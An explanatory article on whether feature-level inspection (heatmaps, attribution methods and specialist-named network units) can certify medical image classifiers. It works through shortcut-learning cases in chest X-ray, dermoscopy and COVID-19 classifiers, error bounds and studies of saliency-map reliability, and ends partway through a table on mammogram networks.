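# Can inspecting a classifier's learned features certify it for medical diagnosis?

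## What is inspected and what a certificate has to show

A medical image classifier is a trained network that turns an image, such as a chest X-ray, a mammogram or a photograph of a mole, into a score for each diagnosis it covers. Developers collect thousands of images with known diagnoses, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights until its scores agree with those labels, so nobody writes down the rules it uses. In older systems, experts chose by hand which properties of an image should count, such as the spiky border of a cancer (van der Velden, Kuijf and colleagues, 2021, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in deep learning-based medical image analysis*). A deep network learns these properties, called features, from the data, and a radiologist may or may not accept them.

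A hospital or regulator deciding whether to approve a classifier can test it on patients and count the errors. It can also use feature-level inspection, which means judging the classifier by examining its learned features, its explanations and the outputs they lead to. Developers increasingly offer this kind of evidence, and a reviewer has to decide how far it can support a certificate. That depends on how the classifier reaches a diagnosis, how classifiers have failed before, and what the certificate promises.

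### From image to diagnosis

Most of the classifiers at issue are convolutional networks, which consist of layers of units. Each unit, also called a channel or filter, has a small grid of weights. The network slides this grid across the image and, at each position, multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. These sums form the unit's feature map, which shows how strongly the unit responds at each place. Units in the next layer do the same to the previous layer's maps, so later units can respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The maps also become coarser in later layers. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used DenseNet-121, a common design with about seven million weights that reduces an X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels to final maps of 7 × 7 cells.

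In its last steps, the network averages each final map over all its cells (global average pooling). This leaves one number per unit and discards the information about where the unit responded. The network then multiplies each average by a weight and adds the results and a constant to get the score.

A toy network with a 2 × 2 grid and only two final units can stand in for the real thing. The first unit responds to lung opacity, the whitish haze that pneumonia can cause. The second responds to a hospital marker, a metal token that technicians at one hospital place beside the patient. For one patient the maps hold these values:

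| Cell | Lung-opacity map | Hospital-marker map |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 1.6 |
| Top right | 0.8 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0.8 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The score is 2 × mean opacity + 3 × mean marker − 1, which comes to 0.8 + 1.2 − 1 = 1.0. The network converts a score *s* into a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), so a score of 1.0 becomes 0.73. If the hospital sets its threshold at 0.6, the patient counts as positive for pneumonia.

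The toy model is unrealistic in two ways. Its units have names, whereas a real network has about a thousand final units, all unnamed. Its output of 0.73 is also treated as a probability, although no one has checked that 73% of such patients are ill. Zech and colleagues did check their classifier's outputs, by comparing predicted with observed risk across hospitals. The slope of that relation should be 1, but it ranged from 0.047 to 10.4, depending on where the classifier was trained and tested.

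Three measures of performance recur in this field. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the classifier calls positive. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it calls negative. Lowering the threshold for a positive call raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC does depend on the mix of patients tested, which was central to the first large study of how well pneumonia classifiers generalize between hospitals.

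### Three shortcuts

The optimisation procedure favours whatever predicts the label. It cannot distinguish a symptom from a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the disease.

Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network in Indiana. They trained one pneumonia classifier on NIH and Mount Sinai images together. It reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those two sites and 0.815 on patients from Indiana. When they split the first test set by site, the same classifier scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients and 0.733 on NIH's. This result is more revealing than the drop in Indiana, because it shows that much of the classifier's apparent skill depended on mixing patients from the two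 sites in one test set.

The explanation is that pneumonia was labeled far more often in Mount Sinai's radiographs (34.2%) than in NIH's (1.2%). Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUROC of 0.861 on the mixed test set. About 91% of the positive images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the negative ones from NIH, and the AUROC of a two-level ranking is the average of those two shares.

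The group trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the image alone, and it recognised 22,050 of 22,062 NIH radiographs and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. The technicians' metal tokens helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own. This shows that the images contain the information, but not whether the pneumonia classifier used it. To test that, the group assembled five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. With an even split, the AUROC was 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. With pneumonia in 9.9% of Mount Sinai's patients and 0.1% of NIH's, the first figure rose to 0.899 and the second fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but in all four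 uneven cohorts the classifier did significantly better on new patients from the training hospitals than on patients from Indiana.

A year later, *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) reported the same problem in a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in the European market. The classifier had been trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are magnified photographs of the skin. Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with a violet pen before removing it, so Winkler and colleagues photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) without and then with such markings, and made a third version by cropping out the ink.

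| Version of the image | Melanomas caught (of 23) | Benign moles called melanoma (of 107) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The pen markings more than tripled the false alarms, lowering specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%. Each lesion served as its own comparison, so differences between patients cannot account for the change. Winkler and colleagues suggest the cause was that melanomas in the training images were marked more often. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it. Specificity was also higher on the cropped images than on the unmarked ones, so something in the surrounding skin or the framing may have lowered specificity even without ink.

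During the pandemic, many classifiers detected COVID-19 in chest radiographs with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a preprint that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021, examined where the training images had come from. Several groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Any difference between the sources, such as the font, the crop or the way the patient stood, then predicts the disease perfectly, a problem called worst-case confounding.

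DeGrave and colleagues reproduced this approach with two datasets. The first combined 408 COVID-19 images, many of them cut from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 negative images from NIH. The second should have been cleaner, since its positive and negative images both came from the region of Valencia in Spain. Classifiers trained on either dataset reached an AUROC of about 0.99 on new images from the same dataset, but DeGrave and colleagues report between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other dataset. Chance is 0.5, so the classifiers lost roughly half of their margin over chance. (The Allen School (2021), in the university's own news item, describes accuracy less precisely as "reduced by half".) The same gap appeared with simpler networks and in a version of the test that counted only radiographs with visible signs of COVID-19 as positive.

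To find out what the classifiers relied on, the group altered images by hand. In one test, they swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative radiograph. The classifier's output for the negative image rose from odds of about one in a million to about even. The positive image's score fell, but the image would still have counted as positive. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which rarely had as large an effect. These results show that the marker can matter a great deal, but they come from a single pair and so are weak evidence of how much it matters on average.

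It is unclear how much harm this did, if any. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such classifiers was probably "rare or nonexistent", although several hospitals had installed at least one of them, COVID-Net, for purposes he could not establish. The datasets have stayed in use longer. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested COVID-19 datasets with networks that respond only to one suspected cue, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative patients, the dataset contains a shortcut. COVIDx, an early open dataset from computer scientists, contained two, sharpness and contrast. Three datasets curated by medical professionals contained neither. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) reports that the problem is not limited to the pandemic or to one kind of network, and that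 more data does not necessarily fix it.

### The claim and its bound

Certifying a classifier means making a claim about an intended use in an intended population and supporting it with evidence and a bound on error. For example, the claim might be that "in adults who come to an emergency department with a cough, this network misses at most 5% of the pneumonias that a panel of radiologists would find." "This network detects pneumonia" is too vague to certify because it leaves out the population and the error bound. Regulators have their own rules on what the claim must include.

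The intended use matters because the same cue can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. Many of the positive images in the NIH data already show the tube, so a classifier may learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse. Patients in an emergency department have not been treated yet and have no tube, so such a classifier might miss the collapse and doctors might send them home. On a ward where every patient with a collapsed lung has a tube, the classifier would seem to work.

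Suppose a classifier has an unknown failure rate *p* and a tester tries it on *n* independent cases. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* and *n* are both large, a clean record is very unlikely, so seeing one rules out large values of *p*. By convention, testers rule out every *p* for which the chance of a clean record is below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, no failures in *n* independent trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, a result known as the rule of three.

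The melanoma classifier caught all 23 melanomas in the marked images, a sensitivity of 100%. The rule of three puts the upper bound on its miss rate at 3/23, or 13%. Winkler and colleagues give an interval for sensitivity of 85.7% to 100%, which allows a slightly higher miss rate of 14.3%. To promise a miss rate below 1%, a developer would need about 300 melanomas in a row without a miss, and to promise one below 0.1%, about 3,000. A record with a few misses can also support such a bound, but it needs more cases.

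Medical data can easily violate the rule's conditions. The trials must be independent, and ten images of one patient are not. The cases must also come from the intended population, because the bound applies only to the population sampled. Even 3,000 correct diagnoses at a hospital whose images contain a marker are weak evidence of how the classifier will perform at a hospital whose images don't. Each bound also covers only one kind of failure. On the marked images, for example, the melanoma classifier had perfect sensitivity but called more than half of the benign moles cancer.

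### Presence, use and exclusion

Evidence about features supports a certificate less directly. A developer who says that a network "has learned to recognise lung opacity" may mean any of three things, which require very different evidence.

The presence claim is that the network contains a given clinically meaningful feature. The use claim is that the diagnosis depends on that feature. The exclusion claim is that the diagnosis depends on nothing that would make it fail in the intended use.

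In the toy network, the presence claim for lung opacity is true by construction. A second patient from the same hospital, with the same marker but clear lungs, tests the use claim. This patient's opacity map is zero everywhere, so the score is 0 + 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 and the output is 0.55. The threshold is 0.6, so the classifier calls this patient negative and the first one positive. The two patients differ only in the opacity, so the use claim is also true. The classifier is right about both patients at this hospital.

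A third patient has the same opacity as the first but goes to a hospital that does not use the marker. The score is 0.8 + 0 − 1 = −0.2, the output is 0.45, and the classifier misses the pneumonia. If the intended use includes the second hospital, the exclusion claim is false. Moving the threshold does not help, because the healthy patient at the first hospital gets an output of 0.55 and the ill patient at the second gets 0.45. Any threshold low enough to catch the ill patient also raises a false alarm on the healthy one. A reviewer who had heard only about the opacity feature would have had two true statements and no warning of this failure. A heatmap, which shows the parts of an image that contributed to the score, might have revealed the problem, and so might an experiment that removes the marker feature from inside the network.

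Real classifiers behave like this too. In a blog post about his group's work, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, Zech describes a network that detected enlarged hearts in the NIH radiographs. Its heatmaps showed a strong contribution from the heart, but also a contribution from the word PORTABLE, which appears on images from mobile machines. Technicians use those machines for patients who are too sick to leave their beds, many of whom have enlarged hearts. So the network appears to have combined a real sign of disease with an indirect indicator of how ill the patient was. The evidence is a handful of heatmaps, and NIH did not publish which scans were portable, so Zech could not measure how much the indirect indicator contributed.

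The portable scanner also shows why a test at a second hospital does not settle the exclusion claim. Doctors everywhere order portable X-rays for their sickest patients, so the cue would probably keep working at the next hospital. DeGrave and colleagues make the same point about a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, both of which networks could still detect in images from hospitals that were new to them. A shortcut through either could inflate the results of external validation, which tests a network on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data.

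A network can also represent a suspicious feature without relying on it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, cite work in which clinical classifiers often encoded a patient's age or sex, although this did not always drive unfair predictions. Finding a unit that responds to hospital markers is therefore a reason to investigate, but only an experiment can show whether the network's predictions depend on it.

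Of the three claims, exclusion is the one a certificate needs. One well-chosen feature establishes presence and one good experiment can establish use, but exclusion covers everything the diagnosis depends on, including cues that no one has thought to look for. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency-department radiographs from inpatient ones without error, and Zech and colleagues worked out why only after going through the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the files from one of them had black and white reversed. That cue was visible once somebody looked, but some cues are harder to find. Networks can also predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, as Achara and colleagues point out, and clinicians generally cannot identify what in the image reveals it.

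## Checking heatmaps against the anatomy

A heatmap is often the first evidence about a classifier's features that a reviewer sees, and the obvious check is whether its colour falls where the disease would be. If a pneumonia classifier's heatmap highlights the lungs, the classifier seems to be using information from the lungs. How useful this check is depends on how software computes the colours and how well they track errors in real patients.

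### From score to map

The simplest heatmap is the class activation map, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. It swaps two steps at the end of the network. Normally the network averages each final feature map over its cells and then multiplies the averages by their weights. Multiplying first and averaging afterwards gives the same score, but it leaves a value for every cell along the way:

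*M*(*x*, *y*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*)

Here *f*ₖ(*x*, *y*) is the response of unit *k* in the cell at (*x*, *y*), and *w*ₖ is that unit's weight for the diagnosis. In the toy network the weights are 2 for lung opacity and 3 for the hospital marker, so the first patient's map looks like this:

| Cell | 2 × opacity | 3 × marker | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Top right | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
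| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Mean | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Subtracting the constant 1 from the mean of 2.0 gives the score of 1.0. The map therefore breaks down the score exactly, apart from the constant, which belongs to no cell. It also shows the shortcut, because 60% of the heat is in the corner with the marker.

The class activation map requires a network that ends in averaging followed by a single layer of weights. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Grad-CAM*, works for other convolutional networks too. It replaces the weights with gradients, which are the rates at which the score changes as a value inside the network changes. The software runs the image through the network, records the final feature maps *A*ₖ and computes the gradient of the score *s* for every cell of every map. It then averages the gradients over the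 *Z* cells of each map to get one weight per unit:

αₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢⱼ ∂*s*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Finally it adds up the weighted maps and sets negative cells to zero, an operation called ReLU:

*L*(*i*, *j*) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*))

In the toy network, raising one opacity cell by 1 raises the mean opacity by 1/4 and the score by 2/4, so the opacity unit gets a weight of 0.5. The marker unit gets 0.75 by the same calculation. The Grad-CAM map is then 1.2, 0.4, 0 and 0.4. Each value is a quarter of the corresponding value in the class activation map, so the two maps look the same once coloured. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, show that for every network that ends this way, Grad-CAM gives the class activation map divided by the number of cells, with negative cells set to zero.

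The blanking makes a region that lowers the score look the same as a region that has no effect. The map is also coarse. For an X-ray of 320 × 320 pixels, the DenseNet-121 that Chapagai and colleagues used produces a final grid of 10 × 10, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. The smooth contours in the overlay come from enlarging that grid.

In networks with more complicated final layers, the averaged gradients are only an approximation. Selvaraju and colleagues tested the approximation by covering patches of photographs and measuring how much the score changed. Across 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between those changes and the Grad-CAM map averaged 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The rival methods did worse, at 0.168 to 0.220, but 0.254 is still low for a map that people read as an explanation of the network's output.

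LIME and SHAP, the other two common methods, start from the image instead of the final feature maps. As *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) explains, LIME divides the image into patches and runs the classifier on many copies with some patches altered. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, that predicts the score from which patches were left intact. Each patch's weight sets its colour in the heatmap. SHAP compares the image's score with the average score on a set of baseline images and divides the difference among the pixels.

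SHAP's results can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. With a blank image as the baseline, SHAP would assign the toy network's marker a contribution of 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. If the baseline were instead a set of images from the same hospital, all with the same marker, the contribution would be 3 × (0.4 − 0.4) = 0, even though the classifier is unchanged.

### A perfect map and a missed pneumonia

Suppose someone removes the marker from the first patient's X-ray. The top-left cell drops from 4.8 to 0 and the others don't change, leaving a map of 0, 1.6, 0 and 1.6. All the heat is now on the lung, where a radiologist would want it. But the mean has fallen to 0.8 and the score to −0.2, so the classifier misses the pneumonia, as it did for the patient at the hospital without the marker.

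A classifier can also be right when its heatmap highlights the wrong place. The healthy patient at the first hospital has the marker and clear lungs, so all the heat is in the corner, yet the classifier correctly calls that patient negative. The decision depends on how much evidence there is for the disease, but a heatmap shows where that evidence is. Display software usually hides the amount by rescaling each map to its own maximum, so 1.6 in the altered X-ray gets the same bright red as 4.8 in the original.

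A reviewer would see the shortcut in maps from the first hospital. But the classifier misses patients at a hospital that does not use the marker, and maps from there would all look clean.

A shortcut can also lie on the organ itself. The chest tube that reveals a treated collapsed lung runs through the chest, and the differences in sharpness and contrast that distinguished the COVID-19 images in COVIDx can affect the lungs as much as the background. A heatmap that highlights the lung therefore doesn't show whether the network is responding to disease, a tube or blur.

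### A test at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps reveal errors when a classifier moves to a new hospital. They trained two classifiers on the NIH radiographs: DenseNet-121, which slides small grids across the image, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them to each other. They tested both on 21,834 radiographs from NIH, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. With up to twelve findings per radiograph, each classifier made 303,768 decisions. Between 47% and 66% of the positive calls were false alarms, depending on the classifier and the site, so there were many errors that heatmaps could have revealed.

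The first comparison used 520 findings at Stanford. One group of radiologists had outlined each abnormality, and another had marked its most representative point. The radiologists' point fell inside the outline for 88.8% of findings. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside it for 57.5% of findings with the DenseNet and 38.1% with the transformer.

These annotations came from CheXlocalize, a Stanford benchmark from 2022. The benchmark paper had compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists on ten findings, and all seven methods located the findings less accurately overall. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% below that of the radiologists, and the gap was widest for small or irregularly shaped abnormalities. The paper also pointed out that a miss could mean either that the classifier used the wrong part of the image or that it used the right part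 and the heatmap method misrepresented it.

A hit is also ambiguous. With the DenseNet at NIH, the heatmap's brightest point fell on the right place in 96.4% of enlarged hearts, but the heart is in nearly the same place in every frontal X-ray, so a map that always peaked there would score about as well. Only the brightest point counts, so Zech's network, which seemed to combine the heart with the word PORTABLE, would have scored a hit whenever the heart was brighter than the word.

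A new patient's image has no radiologist's outline to compare the heatmap with. Chapagai and colleagues therefore used a measure that needs only the outline of the chest, which software can draw. They divided the share of the heat that falls on the chest by the share of the image the chest occupies, and called the result enrichment. A value of 1 means the heat is no more concentrated on the chest than elsewhere. If three of the toy network's four cells belong to the chest, the first patient's map has an enrichment of 0.40/0.75 = 0.53. The map without the marker, where the classifier is wrong, has an enrichment of 1.00/0.75 = 1.33.

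If plausible maps went with correct decisions, correct positive calls would tend to have higher enrichment than false alarms. The table gives the AUROC for ranking correct calls above false alarms, first by enrichment and then by the classifier's confidence. Confidence is the distance between the classifier's score and the threshold.

| Site (DenseNet-121) | Enrichment alone | Confidence alone | Change from adding enrichment |
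|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to a fuller confidence score, calibrated at NIH, that also considers whether the classifier gave the same output for the mirror image. Across both classifiers and all three sites, the confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011. Chapagai and colleagues' explanation is that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the disease, and that this evidence is in the chest, as it is in a correct call.

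In Hanoi, enrichment alone was informative, yet adding it made the combined score worse. At NIH, among calls with similar confidence, those with more heat on the chest were slightly more often wrong, so the calibration gave enrichment a small negative weight. In Hanoi, this relation was reversed. LIME and SHAP maps showed the same reversal, so Grad-CAM was not the cause.

The evidence for a reversal is weak, since the DenseNet's enrichment at NIH, taken alone, was barely distinguishable from chance, and the transformer showed no such pattern. Much of the change probably came from the mix of findings at each hospital, because enrichment within single findings was close to chance at both. But a hospital does not know its mix of findings and errors in advance, so it cannot know whether more heat on the chest will indicate correct calls or false alarms. In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident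 half of the DenseNet's positive calls cut the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the most heat on the chest cut it to 50.3%, and at NIH the same rule raised it slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

Missed findings resembled the toy patient without the marker. Chapagai and colleagues paired the DenseNet's missed cases with correct negatives, and the missed case had the more chest-centred map in 65% to 78% of pairs, depending on the site. The evidence in these missed cases was strong but fell short of the threshold. Enrichment did help a little here at the new hospitals, but only after the group recalibrated it with labelled patients from each site.

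Heatmaps are badly suited to showing the worst failure, which was in detecting edema, or fluid in the lungs. The DenseNet caught 42.4% of edema cases at NIH but only one of 121 (0.8%) at Stanford, where the transformer caught none. Both models still ranked patients with edema above most others, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.76, but the threshold from NIH was too high for Stanford's images. A heatmap rescaled to its own maximum doesn't show this problem, but a hospital can correct the threshold using a sample of its own labelled patients.

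Enrichment is a crude measure because heat on the wrong lung still counts as plausible. A radiologist might notice that error, but the study had no human readers. Experiments with clinicians and with planted faults give more direct evidence on whether a radiologist would notice.

### Randomising the network

Some heatmaps have a more basic defect in that they barely depend on the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the image, and compared the maps before and after. A map that stays the same cannot explain anything the network learned. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on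 the correct labels. If a method produced the same maps for a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, those maps would explain nothing about the relation between scan and diagnosis.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation computes gradients from the score back to the image but discards negative values on the way, which produces crisp outlines of objects. Its maps hardly changed when random weights replaced the trained ones, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that requires no training.

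Looking at the maps is a poor substitute for the test. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients while fading the image in from a baseline such as a black picture. In one of its maps, the shape of a bird remained visible after the group had randomised several blocks of layers. A reviewer who saw only the bird would have accepted the map, even though the signs of its values had become meaningless and their rank correlation with the original map was near zero.

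Whether a method passes can depend on the images, though. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test with composite pictures in which only one of several objects determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version, so failing the original test does not prove a method useless for every task.

Chapagai and colleagues ran the weight test on 200 NIH radiographs, and both of their classifiers passed. Randomising the last layer left almost no correlation between the old and new Grad-CAM maps (0.030 for the DenseNet and −0.125 for the transformer). The same maps had failed to separate correct calls from false alarms. Passing shows that a map depends on what the network learned, which can include a shortcut. Replacing the toy network's weights of 2 and 3 with random numbers would change its map, so the map would pass even though the trained network relies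 on the marker.

### What an attribution cannot determine

Better software might fix some of these problems, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that one popular family of methods has a limit. An attribution is the amount of credit a method gives to an input feature. They ask what a user can infer from it about how the classifier would respond if that feature changed, for example whether the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray affect the predicted probability of disease.

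The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the average score on the baseline:

Σⱼ φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)]

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

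There are two conditions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, with part of the baseline lying outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions made of straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks of reasonable size are. Then, for any two behaviours that a user wants to tell apart, such as "the score responds to this feature" and "the score ignores it", every test that uses only the attribution satisfies

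specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity and specificity describe how well the test classifies models, not patients. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no such test can guarantee a better trade-off than guessing.

A single feature is enough to see why. Take the first toy patient, hold the opacity fixed and vary only the mean marker response *m*. The score is then 3*m* − 0.2, which is 1.0 at the patient's value of 0.4 and −0.2 with no marker. If the baseline is the markerless image, completeness requires the marker's attribution to be 1.2. A second network's score might climb from −0.2 to 1.0 by *m* = 0.2 and then stay flat. A third's might rise above 1.0 and be falling back through it at *m* = 0.4. The marker would get 1.2 in both of these networks too, so we can't tell from the attribution whether a slightly stronger marker would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

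In this example, 1.2 does measure the effect of removing the marker, because the baseline happens to be the same image without it. When many features interact, such a value no longer reliably measures the effect of removing one feature, because the method has to divide joint effects among them.

This worst-case result proves that misleading networks exist, but a trained classifier might not be one of them. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of three image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs), changed individual pixels by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the attributions identified the pixels that mattered. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance, as did LIME and plain gradients, which the theorem does not cover. None of the images were medical, and testing single pixels is harsh because a hospital marker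 covers many. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a related impossibility result for much simpler functions, in which a single group of features is correlated, and proposes crediting groups of features instead of individual ones.

The theorem does not rule out several approaches. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, attributions recover the weights, provided the image differs from the baseline. Gradients are reliable for small enough changes. Grad-CAM falls outside the theorem because it has no baseline and gives credit to cells of a feature map, but that does not make it reliable.

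A reviewer can learn most by changing the feature and running the classifier again. Bilodeau and colleagues show that *n* random changes detect a real dependence with probability 1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))^*n*, without false alarms, where δ is the size of the allowed change, ε is the smallest response that counts and *L* is a limit on how steeply the score can vary. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and *L* = 1, five runs detect a dependence on one pixel 92% of the time. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and they estimate roughly 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a watermark. A reviewer who only wants to know what happens without the watermark can erase it and run the classifier once per image.

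### What heatmaps are good for

Heatmaps have exposed real shortcuts. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 photographs of each from an image search engine. It did well on other photographs from the search engine, but its accuracy in a later test was only 82%. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair, and the network had misclassified some female doctors as nurses and some male nurses as doctors. The group then checked the training photographs and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of photographs the same and retrained the network, which then reached 90% on a more balanced test set. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, reports that experts and non-experts successfully used explanations to choose between models and to improve untrustworthy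 ones.

The doctor and nurse example worked because the cue was visible, confined to one place and easy to recognise as a stereotype. The map was also only the first step in the investigation. Counts of men and women showed that the data were skewed, and retraining tested whether correcting this helped.

Some medical shortcuts are of this kind. A reviewer who suspects pen ink, a metal marker or the word PORTABLE can check whether the heat falls on it. In a network that ends in averaging, the class activation map also shows how much each cell adds to the score. Heat on the marker is good reason to doubt the exclusion claim and to test the classifier with the marker erased. The absence of heat there is much weaker evidence, because the sample may contain no markers or the classifier may rely on another cue that nobody checked.

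A heatmap can highlight the right organ without showing which feature the network uses there. In an X-ray with an enlarged heart and a pacemaker, a bright patch over the heart could come from a network that measures the heart or from one that detects the pacemaker. To tell which, the reviewer has to know what pattern the units in that patch respond to.

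## Asking specialists to name the network's internal units

To find out what a unit responds to, researchers can collect the images that activate it most strongly and ask a specialist what those images have in common. If they all show a pacemaker, the unit probably responds to pacemakers. Unlike a heatmap, which describes one patient's image, the name a specialist gives a unit should hold for every image the classifier processes.

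### From unit to name

Software first runs images through the network, preferably ones from outside the training set, and records each unit's feature map. For each unit, it ranks the images by the highest value in the map and keeps the top few dozen. It enlarges each map to the size of its image and masks everything outside the region of strongest response, so the specialist can see which part of the image activated the unit. The specialist writes down what these regions share, and the reviewer checks the description against the vocabulary that clinicians use to report the disease.

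The masking step comes from Network Dissection, a method for naming units automatically. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled photographs in which people had labelled more than a thousand concepts, including colours, textures, lamps and horses. For each unit they set a threshold that only 0.5% of its responses exceed, counting every position in every image. The pixels above the threshold form the unit's region, and a score called intersection over union (IoU) measures how well that region matches each concept:

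IoU = (pixels in both the unit's region and the concept) / (pixels in either)

Both counts are totals across the whole collection of images. The unit is named after the highest-scoring concept if its score is above 0.04.

That cut-off is low. Suppose a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels across a set of mammograms, calcifications (small deposits of calcium) cover 3,000, and 200 pixels belong to both. The union is 1,000 + 3,000 − 200 = 3,800 pixels, so the score is 200/3,800 = 0.053. The unit counts as a calcification detector even though 80% of its region lies on something else and it misses 93% of the calcified area. Bau and colleagues wanted to compare networks, and they found that moving the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked. A reviewer judging a single network learns much less from a name that passed at 0.053.

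They also asked people to check the names. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early network they had trained to recognise scenes, raters agreed with an earlier human description for 194 of 256 units. For those units, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names people had written.

### Four mammogram networks

Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018), in *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, applied the procedure to breast cancer, using specialists instead of the automatic score. They took a public database of 2,500 mammography studies and cut each mammogram into overlapping patches. A patch counted as positive if it contained at least 30% of a cancerous lesion, or if a lesion covered at least 30% of the patch. They then took four standard networks pretrained on everyday photographs and trained them further on the patches.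 The AUROC ranged from 0.863 for AlexNet to 0.893 for VGG-16, with Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 in between. In another version of the paper, Wu and colleagues report that Inception-v3 detected 68% of the positive patches and wrongly flagged 2% of the negative ones.

Two breast-imaging radiologists and a medical physicist, all of whom co-wrote the paper, named the units through an online survey. It showed them 40 to 50 units from a network, usually from its final convolutional layer. For each unit, they saw the patches that activated it most strongly, with the active region highlighted, and could open the whole mammogram for context. They then recorded whether the patches showed a recognisable phenomenon and, if so, what it was and how it related to breast cancer.

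The group then compared the descriptions of 134 units with BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's standard vocabulary for reporting mammograms. Many units matched an entry. These are some of the examples they give:

| Network | Specialists' description | BI-RADS category |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Masses with a spiculated (spiky) edge | Mass, margin |
| VGG-16 | Innumerable calcifications | Calcification |
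| ResNet-152 | Architectural distortion | Associated features |
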